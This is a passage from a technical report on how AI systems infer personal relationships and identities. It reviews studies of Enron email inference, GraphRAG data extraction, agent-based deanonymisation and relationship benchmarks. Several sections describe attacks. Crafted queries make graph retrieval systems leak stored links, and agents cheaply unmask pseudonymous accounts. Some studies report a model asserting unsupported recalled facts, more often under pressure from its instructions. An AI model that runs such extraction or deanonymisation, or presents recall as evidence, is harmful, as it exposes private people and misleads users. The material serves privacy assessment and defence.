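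If Dana and Milo worked for the same firm, a model with access to both mailboxes could do something similar. One message might be about a boiler repair, another about whose turn it is to cook, and a third about a lift home. Together, the messages would suggest that Dana and Milo share a home, although none stated it.

Processing all the Enron emails with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee. Cheaper models could search the whole collection for passwords and card numbers for $60 to $100, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably found the affair. This price difference won't protect people for long. Carlini and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini spotted passwords better than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price.

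The Enron result shows that this can happen, but it gives little indication of how often. Carlini and colleagues report one affair, but not how many affairs the model missed or how many innocent friendships it misread. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that false alarms could be common in a search for something rare. A model searched a million web images for sensitive financial information and flagged 210, but only 12 of those contained any.

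The choice of emails is a further weakness. People have studied and written about the Enron collection for two decades, so Claude may have seen the emails or a discussion of this affair in training. Some of its answer could have been recall rather than inference.

A smaller test avoided that problem. One of the researchers supplied 540 photos taken on a phone during 2024. An open model described each photo, and Claude summarised the descriptions. The summary identified members of the researcher's family, with their dates of birth, addresses and professions. The photos are unlikely to have been in the training data, so the test is better evidence that the models read these details from the photos rather than recalling them. However, the details came from scans of documents that stated them, which makes the test weaker evidence of inference.

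When a model infers a link from supplied text, the assessor should be able to identify the passages it relied on. If the assessor removes those passages and asks the question again, the model should no longer report the link. If it still does, it is using either other evidence in the collection or something it learned in training.

### Telling reading from recall

A model given documents can still use facts it memorized in training. Wang and Song (2026) tested this in *When the Text Is Silent* using the names of 995 famous people. They wrote short texts about an ordinary person, gave that person a celebrity's name and asked three commercial models to record facts such as occupation, age and country from the text alone. For comparison, they used the same texts with names that belonged to nobody famous.

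When the text contradicted the models' prior information about the celebrity, all three followed the text. They differed when the text gave no answer and the correct response was "cannot determine". Two of the models almost always gave that response for occupation, age and country. The third, GPT-5.6 Luna, filled in the celebrity's occupation 17.0% of the time, age bracket 14.9% and country 6.8%. It never did this for the made-up names.

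Of the 359 unsupported answers, 354 were true of the celebrity, so an assessor who checked only for correctness would have passed nearly all of them. The same could happen with links. A report that two people in a set of emails are married may be right even though nothing in the emails supports it. The reader would then believe that the emails had exposed the marriage.

The figure for occupation also depended on the instructions. It rose from 17.0% to 25.7% when Wang and Song told GPT-5.6 Luna that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project, and to 29.3% when they offered a bonus for every specific answer. An assessor should therefore read a system's instructions and be more suspicious of its links if the instructions discourage answers such as "I don't know".

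Replacing the names with a neutral label stopped the problem completely. An assessor can do the same with a set of emails, using "Person A" and "Person B". If the model still reports the link, the text probably supports it, but if the link disappears, the names contributed to the inference.

A name may be legitimate evidence of a link, since two people with the same rare surname may well be related. Replacing the names doesn't always hide who people are, because a model may recognise a well-known story from its details. Wang and Song tested attributes of celebrities but no links between people. The unsupported answers in their tests occurred only for people the model recognised, which suggests that recall is a much smaller problem when the emails are about people like Dana and Milo.

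### Systems that store relationships as a graph

A large archive may be too long or too expensive to put through a model for every question. Many systems therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step picks out passages related to the question and the model answers from those. But the search may find only part of the evidence. If it finds the line about the garden and misses Dana's post about the race, the model has less evidence for the link.

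Graph-based retrieval is meant to solve this. When an operator loads an archive, a language model reads it and writes an entry, often with a short description, for each person, place and organisation, and for each relationship between them. These entries form a network like those used in older link prediction, but the model builds it from ordinary sentences. When someone asks about Dana, the system retrieves Dana's entry and the relationships attached to it.

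Such a system might record "Dana is Milo's partner" when somebody loads the newsletter, before anyone has asked about either of them. Later answers reuse this record, even though it is only one reading of an ambiguous line and may omit the possibility that the two are siblings. Because the system does this for the whole archive, it may also store links between people no user has asked about.

Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how much of this stored information an outsider could extract just by asking questions. They loaded 5,000 Enron emails into an ordinary retrieval system and two graph-based ones, and sent 250 queries in each test. When the queries targeted particular information, GraphRAG, one of the graph-based systems, disclosed up to 74% of the relationships it retrieved. Ordinary retrieval disclosed 3% to 6%, depending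 on the model that wrote the answers.

On average, 74% of the relationships retrieved for each query were disclosed, which is far less than 74% of the whole graph. But disclosures accumulate across queries. In a parallel test on medical conversations, 250 queries exposed more than 27% of all the people, conditions and other entities in the graph, and the total was still rising.

The wording of the queries also had a large effect. In the Enron test, a generic request to repeat the retrieved text extracted only 0.2% of the relationships, while a request designed for this type of system extracted 74%. An operator who tries a few obvious questions and sees no leak therefore has little evidence that the system is secure.

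In a test with queries unrelated to the emails, GraphRAG leaked 5,906 passages word for word. Only 109 of them came from the emails, and the rest came from descriptions that a model had written when it built the graph. An outsider could therefore obtain the statement that Dana is Milo's partner without the line about the garden, which is the only way to tell how weak the evidence was.

An entry for the pair in the graph indicates this route. The operator can look up the entry and should be able to trace it to the passage that produced it. Deleting the newsletter from the archive might not remove the entry, so an assessor should check both the archive and the graph.

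### Searching the web and joining accounts

An agent uses what it finds in one search to decide what to search for next. Chen and colleagues measured how much difference searching makes by varying the tools used to answer factual questions about the same 30 researchers. The results for GPT-4o show this difference, with human experts for comparison.

| Method | Facts reported per person | Share that were correct |
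|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 3.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 7.6 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o with web search and extended reasoning | 9.2 | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o in an agent built for the study | 70.3 | 92.4% |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% |

The human experts took about 18 minutes per person. The GPT-4o agent took about five minutes and reported more than four times as many facts, though it refused to work on 30% of the people. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 3.8% of its facts right with search and extended reasoning, but 93.1% in the purpose-built agent. A weak result from one product therefore doesn't show that the underlying model is harmless.

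Chen and colleagues chose researchers because they have unusually full public records, and called this a worst case. The percentages also cover facts of all kinds, so they don't measure how accurately an agent would infer relationships.

Those searches started from a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case of starting from only an account, like the one Dana uses to post about the race. Nobody can normally check whether an anonymous account has been matched to the right person, so the researchers used people who had openly linked their account on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profile. They removed the identifying details from the forum accounts and tested whether a program could match them to the right profiles.

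The program used language models to summarise what people had written, find similar profiles and compare the closest candidates. It could give no answer if its confidence was below a set threshold. When the researchers set the threshold so that 90% of its answers were right, it found 68.3% of the true matches among 1,000 candidate accounts, and 55.2% among about 89,000. When 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1%. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous film ratings, found 0.1% by comparing lists of traits such as employers, cities and programming languages.

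People who had written more were easier to match. In another test, Lermen and colleagues separated Reddit users' posts in a general film forum from their posts in smaller specialist ones, then tried to match the two sets using only the users' opinions of films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

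In another experiment, an agent searched the open web to identify people from edited summaries of 338 Hacker News accounts. It named the right person for 226 accounts and the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

A more realistic test used interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The researchers ran the agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It gave names for 11 of them, and the researchers judged 9 of the names correct. For the people the agent tried, 9 out of 33 is a better measure of its performance than the 9 out of 125 often reported. Both figures are uncertain because the researchers had no list of the real names and had to judge the matches by hand.

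The high success rates on Hacker News probably don't apply to everyone. People who link their accounts publicly may take less care about what they post, and Lermen and colleagues accept that this could have inflated the share of people they found. The main tests also guaranteed that each person had a match among the candidates, which makes a wrong answer less likely than in a real search. Recall from training could have helped too, since the models had probably seen posts from both sites. But recall can't explain all of the success, because giving the models more time to reason improved the results at the strictest thresholds.

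In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a short summary of the study, Lermen suggests a rough test for a particular account. If a team of smart investigators could work out who wrote the posts, an agent probably can too.

All of these tests involved identifying people, and none covered relationships between them. But identifying an account can expose many links at once. Pseudonymous posts often contain phrases such as "my wife", "my boss" and "my brother's new flat", which reveal little while the writer is unknown. Once someone connects the account to a person named Dana, "my boss" is probably the person listed as head of Dana's department, and "my brother" is one of very few people. Every remark Dana has made about them, perhaps over many years, can then be tied to an identifiable person. If the match is wrong, those remarks are attributed to the wrong person and linked to that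 person's family and colleagues.

Links can also help identify the account's owner. Lermen and colleagues removed identifying details from the accounts, but their rules left in the names of people connected to the writer, on the grounds that such names were too broad to identify anyone alone. Those names may still have narrowed the search. If Dana's posts mention a partner called Milo who runs half-marathons, someone could use race results to find Dana.

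The best evidence of this route is the agent's log of searches and pages. The log should include a step at which the agent decided that the pseudonymous account was Dana's. The assessor should examine that step first, because everything the account reveals about Dana depends on it. The order of the log can also help show where the idea of a link between Dana and Milo came from. If the agent searched for them together before opening any page that connected them, either the user suggested the link, or the model had already recalled or guessed it and was looking for pages to support it.

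## Testing how well a system infers relationships

To measure how often a system infers relationships correctly, a tester needs a set of pairs of people whose relationships the tester already knows. Tracing one link back to its evidence checks only that link. Most published tests measure a related skill, such as following family relationships through a set of articles, telling friends from strangers in a recording, or working out one person's marital status. Their scores can therefore be a misleading measure of how well a system links two named people.

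### Designing a test

The tester first has to decide whose relationships to use. With invented people, the tester knows every answer and exposes nobody, but whoever writes the texts also decides how obvious the clues are. Consenting participants provide real behaviour and can confirm their relationships, though people with a relationship to hide are unlikely to volunteer. Published collections such as the Enron emails contain real correspondence, but the tester usually can't ask the writers how they knew each other, and the model's training data may include information about them.

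A test can also use stated links, implied links or both. A phrase like "my brother Milo" states the link, so the system only has to read it. If the text says only that two people share a boiler, the system has to infer how they are linked. The tester should report the two scores separately, because good results on the easy stated links can hide poor results on the implied ones.

A test should include some questions that the available text can't settle. The three texts about Dana and Milo, for example, fit several relationships, so the right response is "cannot tell". A test that forces a choice rewards lucky guesses on such questions. If the test allows "cannot tell", the tester should report both how often the system gave an answer and how often those answers were right.

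A test needs unlinked pairs as much as linked ones, to measure how often a system infers a link that doesn't exist. The main Facebook partner test had no unlinked pairs, so it couldn't measure this. Some unlinked pairs should look linked, such as colleagues who share lifts or strangers with the same rare surname. Using equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs will make precision look higher than it would be in a real search.

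Finally, the tester has to rule out memorised answers. They can use newly generated names or neutral labels, and check that the system does no better than guessing when it doesn't have the documents.

### Families and friends in invented worlds

*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a new fictional world for every test. It creates family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or child. It then makes each pair of people friends with the same probability, and gives each person a name, a birth date that fits the family tree, a job and a hobby. It uses templates to write a short article about each person. The only relationships the articles state are friendships and immediate family relationships, so a model has to combine several articles to work out who someone's nephews and cousins are.

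A typical question is "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?" The model must find David's friend, then the friend's siblings, then their sons. The program deduces the correct answers from its own records, so the answer key is complete.

Many questions have several correct answers, so the test uses F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

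If David's friend has four nephews and a model names two of them plus one wrong person, its precision is 67%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 57%.

Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 500 questions per world. GPT-4o's results depended a lot on how it received the articles.

| How GPT-4o got the articles | F1, 50 people | F1, 500 people | F1, 5,000 people |
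|---|---|---|---|
| All of them in the context window, with step-by-step reasoning | 50.7% | 41.0% | Too long to fit |
| One search for the four most relevant articles | 20.5% | 13.6% | 10.1% |
| An agent that searched repeatedly | 38.7% | 37.4% | 36.9% |

Making the world 100 times larger barely affected the agent. A large archive therefore gives people little protection from an agent, at least when every article names its subject.

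The number of steps mattered much more. In the 50-person worlds, models that had all the articles or could search repeatedly scored almost perfectly on the easiest questions and got worse as the number of steps grew. With a single search, scores were near zero by five steps. A search for "the nephew of the friend of David" can find David's article but not the friend's, because the friend's name isn't known yet.

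The averages in the table include many long chains, so they understate the risk for relationships that take only one or two steps to find. The models in the table also date from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

The skill is also easy to teach. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, trained small models on invented worlds, including PhantomWiki's, and tested them on multi-step questions about real subjects. Training on PhantomWiki raised the smallest model's F1 by between 56% and 131% relative to its starting value. An assessor should therefore ask whether a developer has trained a model on material like the test. New names rule out memorised answers, but a model trained on similar questions still has an advantage.

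Replacing words with symbols is a stricter control. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, small worlds of six people with four kinds of relationship: friend, enemy, parent and child. Average accuracy fell from 93.0% for chains of two relationships to 82.4% for chains of five. But half of those questions asked only for a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)), not the person it referred to. When the models had to name the person, average accuracy was 79.8%, and it fell to 66.1% when arbitrary symbols replaced the names and relationship words. Human participants also found the symbols harder, so the drop may overstate how much memorisation had helped.

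In all these worlds, the right answer follows from what the text states. None of the articles contains an ambiguous remark, such as thanks to two people for the use of "their garden". The scores therefore measure how well a model follows a chain of relationships, but not how readily it reads too much into such a remark.

### Deducing one relationship from others

Relationships constrain one another, and a program can use these constraints to infer missing relationships and find errors. *Symbolic Thought* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with seven types of rule, four that add relationships and three that detect conflicts.

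| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | If Dana is Milo's sibling, Milo is Dana's sibling |
| Inversion | If Dana manages Milo, Milo reports to Dana |
| Composition | If Dana is married to Milo and Rosa is Milo's mother, Rosa is Dana's mother-in-law |
| Hierarchy | If Dana is Milo's sibling, Dana is also Milo's relative |
| Incompatible | Dana can't be both Milo's sibling and Milo's spouse |
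| Asymmetric | If Dana is Milo's parent, Milo can't be Dana's parent |
| Exclusive | If Dana is married to Milo, Dana can't be married to Piotr as well |

Models were not very good at applying such rules. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 some relationships and asked what else followed, 71.9% of its deductions were right, and it found 55.0% of those it should have made. A separate test asked whether two relationships conflicted. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "unsure", and "unsure" was correct whenever the two human experts had disagreed. GPT-4.1 was right 57.3% of the time and GPT-4o mini 30.6%.

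Finding relationships in whole narratives was harder still. On 19 historical, biographical, news and fictional texts, GPT-4.1 had 30.9% precision and 36.4% recall. Adding the rules raised these to 35.1% and 41.2%. The models often missed in-law relationships that the text didn't state, and they got the direction of relationships wrong, for example by labelling a child as the father.

Some of the errors were partly right. In one story, a priest comforts a man with a drinking problem and persuades him to get treatment. Human readers called the priest a helper, whereas the models described him as someone who received information from the man, which is true but omits the help he gave. A tester has to decide in advance whether such an answer counts as right.

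The answer key can also be wrong. People who annotated these texts without help found only 57% to 67% of the relationships in the final key, compared with 86% to 91% when they used the program. This comparison exaggerates the program's benefit, because the final key included relationships that the program had suggested. Still, a key compiled by one reader will probably omit some true relationships, and a system that finds them will be marked wrong. Before calculating precision, the tester should check the text for every reported relationship that is missing from the key.

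An assessor can apply the conflict rules to any system's output without knowing the people's actual relationships. If the output lists Dana as both Milo's sibling and his spouse, at least one link is false. Passing this check is much weaker evidence that the links are correct, because false links can be consistent with each other. The rules must also account for dates, since Dana could have been married to Piotr before marrying Milo.

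### Friends and strangers in recorded conversations

The Seamless Interaction dataset contains more than 4,000 hours of conversation between pairs of people who consented to the recording and its use in research. For many pairs, it also records whether they already knew each other and how. Several recent tests use it because the correct answers are facts about the speakers rather than a reader's impression.

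*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models and people can tell if two speakers have met before from a 20-second clip, presented as a transcript, a sound recording or a video. The researchers selected 96 pairs, half of them strangers, with nobody in more than one pair. All the pairs were discussing the same type of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. This shared task removed most of the content that would normally reveal a friendship, leaving mainly the way the two people talked.

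The comparison covers 14 models from seven companies. It has 26 entries because some models appear several times, in different media or with different reasoning settings. These are some of the results for transcripts.

| Who read the transcript | Right overall | Acquainted pairs recognised | Strangers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 56.2% | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, without extended reasoning | 55.2% | 25.0% | 85.4% |
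| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.1% | 14.6% | 89.6% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Average person | 49.9% | 54.6% | 45.3% |

GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, came first with 54 right answers out of 96. With so few pairs, it would have needed about 59 to make guessing an unlikely explanation, so its first place is very little evidence of skill. No model reading transcripts did reliably better than chance, and neither did the people.

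GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large behaved very differently, although their overall scores were only six points apart. GPT-4o mini called only 14 pairs acquainted, and ten of them were. Mistral Large called 84 pairs acquainted, and 42 of them were. In a search for links, GPT-4o mini would miss most of them and Mistral Large would report many false ones. Most of the models reading transcripts leaned towards "stranger". Girard and colleagues used only one wording of the question, so another wording might change this tendency.

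Hearing the conversation helped. With sound, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a majority vote of the human listeners. With video, the best model was again right 66.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the human majority. Neither difference was statistically reliable. Three of the audio models often declined to answer, and one responded to only 28% of the clips. Girard and colleagues left these refusals out of the accuracy figures and reported them separately.

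*Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used whole conversations instead of short clips. It tested GPT-5 mini on transcripts in several arrangements. The most accurate, in which three copies of the model competed to give the best answer, scored 71.2%. Always answering "familiar" would have scored 72.7%, because 441 of the 607 conversations were between people who knew each other.

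The comparison slightly understates the model's performance, since a fixed answer of "familiar" never identifies a stranger. Averaging the F1 scores for "familiar" and "stranger" gives 62.5% for the best arrangement and about 42% for the fixed answer. The transcripts therefore contained some useful evidence, but far too little to justify a conclusion about a particular pair.

Guan and colleagues also asked what kind of relationship the acquainted speakers had. When asked a single direct question, GPT-5 mini recognised 62.6% of the conversations between friends, 25.5% of those between romantic partners and 2.0% of those between relatives.

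The 2% figure for relatives is probably too low because of mismatched labels. The model could answer "siblings" or "parent/child", but the answer key labelled all 102 of these conversations "family". Guan and colleagues don't mention counting the specific answers as correct. Their overall F1 for transcripts equals the sum of the scores for the four kinds of relationship in the test, divided by ten rather than four. This suggests that the model gave several answers that weren't in the key and were marked wrong. If so, a model that correctly recognised a brother and sister would have been marked wrong, and the 2% isn't good evidence that models can't recognise relatives. Testers can avoid this problem by grouping specific labels under general ones before scoring.

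The larger GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether people knew each other 65.7% of the time, compared with 67.7% for GPT-5 mini, and its accuracy fell to 62.2% at its highest reasoning setting. Guan and colleagues suggest that the task depends less on long deductions than on combining faint clues from many parts of a conversation. Neither size nor extra reasoning reliably improved the results here, so an assessor would have to test the stronger models released since then.

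The number of conversations also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test set in *DyShip* (Sturges, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) has 607 conversations from the same dataset, but only 55 pairs of people. A system that misjudges one pair may repeat the mistake in all of that pair's conversations, so testers should use the number of pairs, not conversations, to calculate how certain a result is.

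Sturges and colleagues trained classifiers, rather than a language model, on the sound of about 42,000 other conversations. The best could tell acquainted pairs from strangers 87.8% of the time. Their best single classifier for kinship was right 85.2% of the time, only slightly better than the score of about 83% from always answering "not related". But a combination of the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.916, so the voices did contain evidence of kinship. A company that keeps call recordings may therefore be able to infer links that a language model would miss in the transcripts.

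Two people may see the same relationship differently, and a single label such as "friends" can't show that one of them hopes for more. The video test in *PIVOTSBench* (2026) covers this with questions about how each person interprets the relationship.

### Why the content matters more than the manner

The results from transcripts were probably worse than those of the Enron study, in which a model identified a marriage and an affair from emails, mainly because the texts were about different things. Mentions of groceries, errands and lifts to work are evidence of a shared life, but two spouses discussing whether they would rather fly or be invisible may reveal almost nothing about their marriage. Girard and colleagues also cite research in which GPT-4o identified relationships in film dialogue well above chance. Scriptwriters have to show the audience what the characters are to each other,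 so their dialogue contains more of these clues than most real conversations.

These results suggest that evidence that two people share a life helps a model infer their relationship far more than how they speak. No single test shows this directly, because the studies used different people, models and amounts of text. A better test would use the same pairs of people, remove the passages about homes, relatives and routines, and measure how much the score fell.

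An assessor can't take FriendBench's results as reassurance about a system that reads people's mailboxes. The benchmark uses twenty seconds of a party game, which is close to the least revealing text two people could produce, whereas a mailbox can hold a year of household messages, some of the most revealing text there is.

### Profiles of one person

Other tests measure how well a model can build a profile of a single person. Robin Staab and colleagues helped establish this line of research in 2023 by using language models to infer fixed categories of personal details from online posts. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction. Its system, AutoProfiler, uses four agents to plan the work, collect a user's posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions.

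The researchers ran the system with GPT-4 on 250 pseudonymous Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. The system rated its confidence in every detail from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 details and agreed with every one rated 4 or 5. Those ratings made up about 98% of the total.

The researchers couldn't ask the users whether the details were true, so they judged whether each conclusion was a fair reading of the posts. If Dana had jokingly called a housemate "my husband", the system and both researchers could have made the same mistake.

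Invented users avoid this problem. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called SopriBench, which has 50 invented users with 500 posts and 1,569 images. Each user has 28 attributes, including "marital status" and "family member", and the posts reveal about 16 on average. Nearly two thirds of the revealed attributes require clues from more than one post.

The main score takes account of how precise and how sensitive each correct answer is:

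exposure score = the sum of (precision of the answer × sensitivity) / the sum of all sensitivities

"Precision of the answer" means how specific a correct answer is, from 0 to 1. Suppose Dana's posts reveal a home address with a sensitivity of 4 and a hobby with a sensitivity of 1. If a system gets the hobby exactly right but finds only the city of the address, which earns half credit, it scores (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 5, or 0.6. A simple count would treat both attributes as correct.

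The best system, an agent using several models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferred 71% of the revealed attributes at some level of detail and had an exposure score of 0.55. When Peng and colleagues removed the step that checked its evidence, the share of attributes it inferred rose to 74%, but its exposure score fell to 0.50. The system made more guesses, and more of them were vague or concerned less sensitive attributes.

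Both figures cover only the attributes that the posts were meant to reveal, so a system could make many false statements about other attributes without lowering its score. The 71% is therefore closer to recall than to precision.

A system can score well on these tests without being able to link two named people. One of SopriBench's invented users "lives with parents and a brother", and a system can infer that without identifying the brother, which would require picking him out of everyone he might be. Marital status is also easier to guess than someone's identity, because it has only a few possible values and some are much more common than others. Neither test measures how often a system links two people who have no relationship.

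A tester could adapt SopriBench's method to measure how well a system infers relationships. The tester would create some users as couples, relatives or colleagues, rather than creating each user separately, and scatter clues to each relationship across both people's posts. Other users would have similar routines but no connection. The system would have to name each linked pair and the kind of link, and every pair it reported would count towards its precision.

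## Estimating how many inferred links are false

A test can measure how often a system finds true links and how often it reports links that don't exist. Someone who reads that Dana and Milo are a couple needs to know how likely that report is to be true, which also depends on how common couples were among the pairs the system examined. As a result, 99% of the links a system reports can be true in one search, and almost none in another.

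### From test scores to precision

If a system examines N pairs, the expected numbers of true and false reports are:

true reports = N × base rate × recall

false reports = N × (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Dividing the true reports by all reports gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

A hypothetical system has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a broad search for undisclosed couples, someone uses it to check every pair among a company's 10,000 employees. There are 49,995,000 pairs, of which perhaps 100 are couples. In a narrow search, someone uses it to check 200 pairs they already suspect, of which 20 are couples.

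| | Broad search | Narrow search | Narrow search, 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs examined | 49,995,000 | 200 | 200 |
| True reports | 90 | 18 | 18 |
| False reports expected | 49,995 | 0.18 | 9 |
| Precision | 0.18% | 99% | 67% |

The 99% figure is too high because people pick pairs who share an address, travel together or have lunch every day, rather than 200 random pairs. The 180 pairs who aren't couples will therefore include housemates, siblings and close friends. A system most easily mistakes these pairs for couples, so a false-positive rate measured on random pairs doesn't apply to them. If the rate for such pairs is 5%, a third of the reported couples are false, and if it is 10%, half are.

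Working with odds can be easier. A report of a link should multiply the odds that the link exists by recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. In the narrow search, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 100 to 1. In the broad search, they start at about 1 to 500,000 and rise to about 1 to 555.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the inferred links are false. In the broad search, this system classifies 99.9% of the pairs correctly, but a program that never reported a link would get 99.9998% right. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) warned that in a network of millions, even a method with an AUC of 0.99 can have very low precision. *Attribute-Enhanced Similarity Ranking for Sparse Link Prediction* (2024) adds that when links are rare, even the top-ranked candidates may be more likely false than true.

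For half of the reports in the broad search to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1.8 in a million. Few tests could detect a rate that low. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no errors in n tries, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. After a test of 1,000 unlinked pairs with no errors, the rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that the rate was low enough would take a test of about 1.7 million unlinked pairs with no errors.

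### Finding one person among many

Many searches start with one person and ask who their partner is, or start with an account and ask who owns it. A system can then name the wrong person when there is a right one, or name somebody when there is nobody to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision that covers both errors:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

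Here π is the chance that the right person is among the candidates. When that person is there, TPR is how often the system names them and FMR is how often it names someone else. FPIR is how often it names anyone when the right person isn't there.

Suppose a system looks for each employee's partner among the rest of the staff. When an employee has a partner at the company, it names the right person 60% of the time and the wrong person 10% of the time. When an employee doesn't, it still names somebody 20% of the time. If 60% of employees had a partner at the company, 72% of the names it gave would be right, compared with 24% if only 10% of employees did.

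A strict threshold can help, but its benefit is hard to measure. Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their program could still find about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision. That would require no more than about one false match per million unmatched accounts. Their test had only about 5,000 such accounts, so they must have based the result on seeing no false matches among them. By the same rule of thumb, the actual false-match rate could be as high as 0.06%, in which case precision would be about 1.5%.

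Several people may also fit the same details. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to estimate k, the number of people who share everything a text reveals about its writer. With no other information, the chance of picking the right person is 1/k. Suppose Dana's posts give the partner's age group and finishing time, and Milo is one of four runners in the race who fit. Milo then has a one in four chance of being the partner. If two people are equally likely to have written the posts, the chance of identifying both the writer and the partner correctly is one in eight.

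Estimating k means multiplying proportions, and it's easy to make a description look too identifying by treating related details as independent. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the writer is a 26-year-old autistic woman from Italy with social anxiety. A model assumed that 10% of autistic women have social anxiety, as in the general population, and estimated that about 92 people fit the description. The proportion among autistic people is nearer half, so the estimate should have been about 461, five times as many.

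Their method avoids this by estimating how common each detail is among people who already fit the related ones. With o3-mini, its answer was within a factor of five of the researchers' estimate 73% of the time, compared with 59% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. That is accurate enough for a warning but too rough for naming someone, since an estimate of two people could mean anything from one to ten. Repeating the estimate helps show when it is unreliable. Over five runs with GPT-4o, the average was within a factor of five for 86% of the posts on which the runs agreed fairly well, but only 49% of the others.

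### Mistaken identity

When a system merges two people with the same name, it gives each of them the other's relatives, partner and employer. Every resulting link may have a genuine source, which makes the error hard to spot.

In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked five models whether pairs of names in sources on the Mongol world referred to the same person. Five of the pairs were identical names belonging to different people. Given only the names, the models got none of these 25 decisions right, although declining to answer also counted as a failure. Given sourced details such as dates, family and office, they got 24 right and declined to answer once. Chen and Zhang chose cases with good evidence about both people, which a line in a newsletter rarely provides.

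The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, made 13 errors when given the sourced details, and in all 13 it judged two different people to be the same person. It got ten of those pairs right when the names were hidden. A matching name can therefore outweigh good evidence that two people are different, so hiding the names is a useful check here too.

Merging errors also occur in large collections. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) used models to build a database of 1.6 million people, places and other things. They checked 100 merges between a mention and an existing entry with the same name, and found that two were wrong. Of 100 merges between different names, such as a nickname and a full name, nine were wrong.

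An agent may never find out there is a second person. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents tasks such as cancelling a reservation for a named customer when two reservations matched the request. If the search tool returned only the first reservation, 36 older agents went ahead 79% of the time, almost exactly as often as when only one reservation existed. The newest Claude and GPT models went ahead at least 93% of the time. When the tool listed both reservations, the older agents went ahead 20% of the time and the newest never did.

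These agents were acting on records, but an agent inferring links has the same problem when it looks up "Milo" in a staff directory. A better model won't help if the directory shows only one Milo. The assessor should check whether the search tool limits its results and look for details that can't belong to one person, such as two home cities in the same month.

### The wrong kind of link

A system can correctly identify two people as linked but mistake the type of relationship. In the narrow search with a 5% false-positive rate, the nine false couples might all be siblings or housemates. In that case, only 18 of the 27 reported pairs would be couples, but all 27 could be living together.

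When this error occurs, the evidence usually fits another relationship just as well. The line about the garden is one example, and a joint mortgage would be only slightly stronger evidence. The link may also be out of date, because an old page can describe a couple who have since separated. The assessor should ask what evidence would probably exist if the two were siblings, and whether the system searched for it.

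### Forced guesses

The question "Who is Dana's partner?" presupposes that Dana has one. "Is Dana seeing Milo or Piotr?" also limits the candidates to those two. A system that has to answer will produce a name even if it has no evidence.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested agents that searched an invented archive of financial documents. An agent that used up its search budget had to answer with whatever it had found. GPT-5.6-sol was right 88% of the time when it answered freely and 44% when it was forced to answer, while Claude Fable 5 was right 87% and 72% of the time. The agents probably ran out of budget on harder questions, which would explain part of the gap, and Sánchez warns that some of the study's conclusions depend on how the grading program marked answers. Even so, a system should label forced answers, because they are much less reliable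 than its other answers.

A user's claims can add to the pressure. In the reservation tests, older agents went ahead 78% of the time instead of 65% when the user said there was only one matching record, although the search result showed two. A model may also favour a particular answer. Girard and colleagues found that the strongest models leaned towards "stranger".

The assessor can detect a forced guess by asking an open question, such as "What does this text show about how Dana and Milo know each other?", and allowing "cannot tell" as an answer. If the model no longer infers a romance, the original wording probably produced that inference.

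### Filling in missing evidence

When a text gives no answer, a model may supply one from memory. In tests by Wang and Song, GPT-5.6 Luna did this with texts about ordinary people who shared celebrities' names, so the remembered details were probably false for the people described. A model could similarly name a singer's spouse as the spouse of a private person who shares the singer's name.

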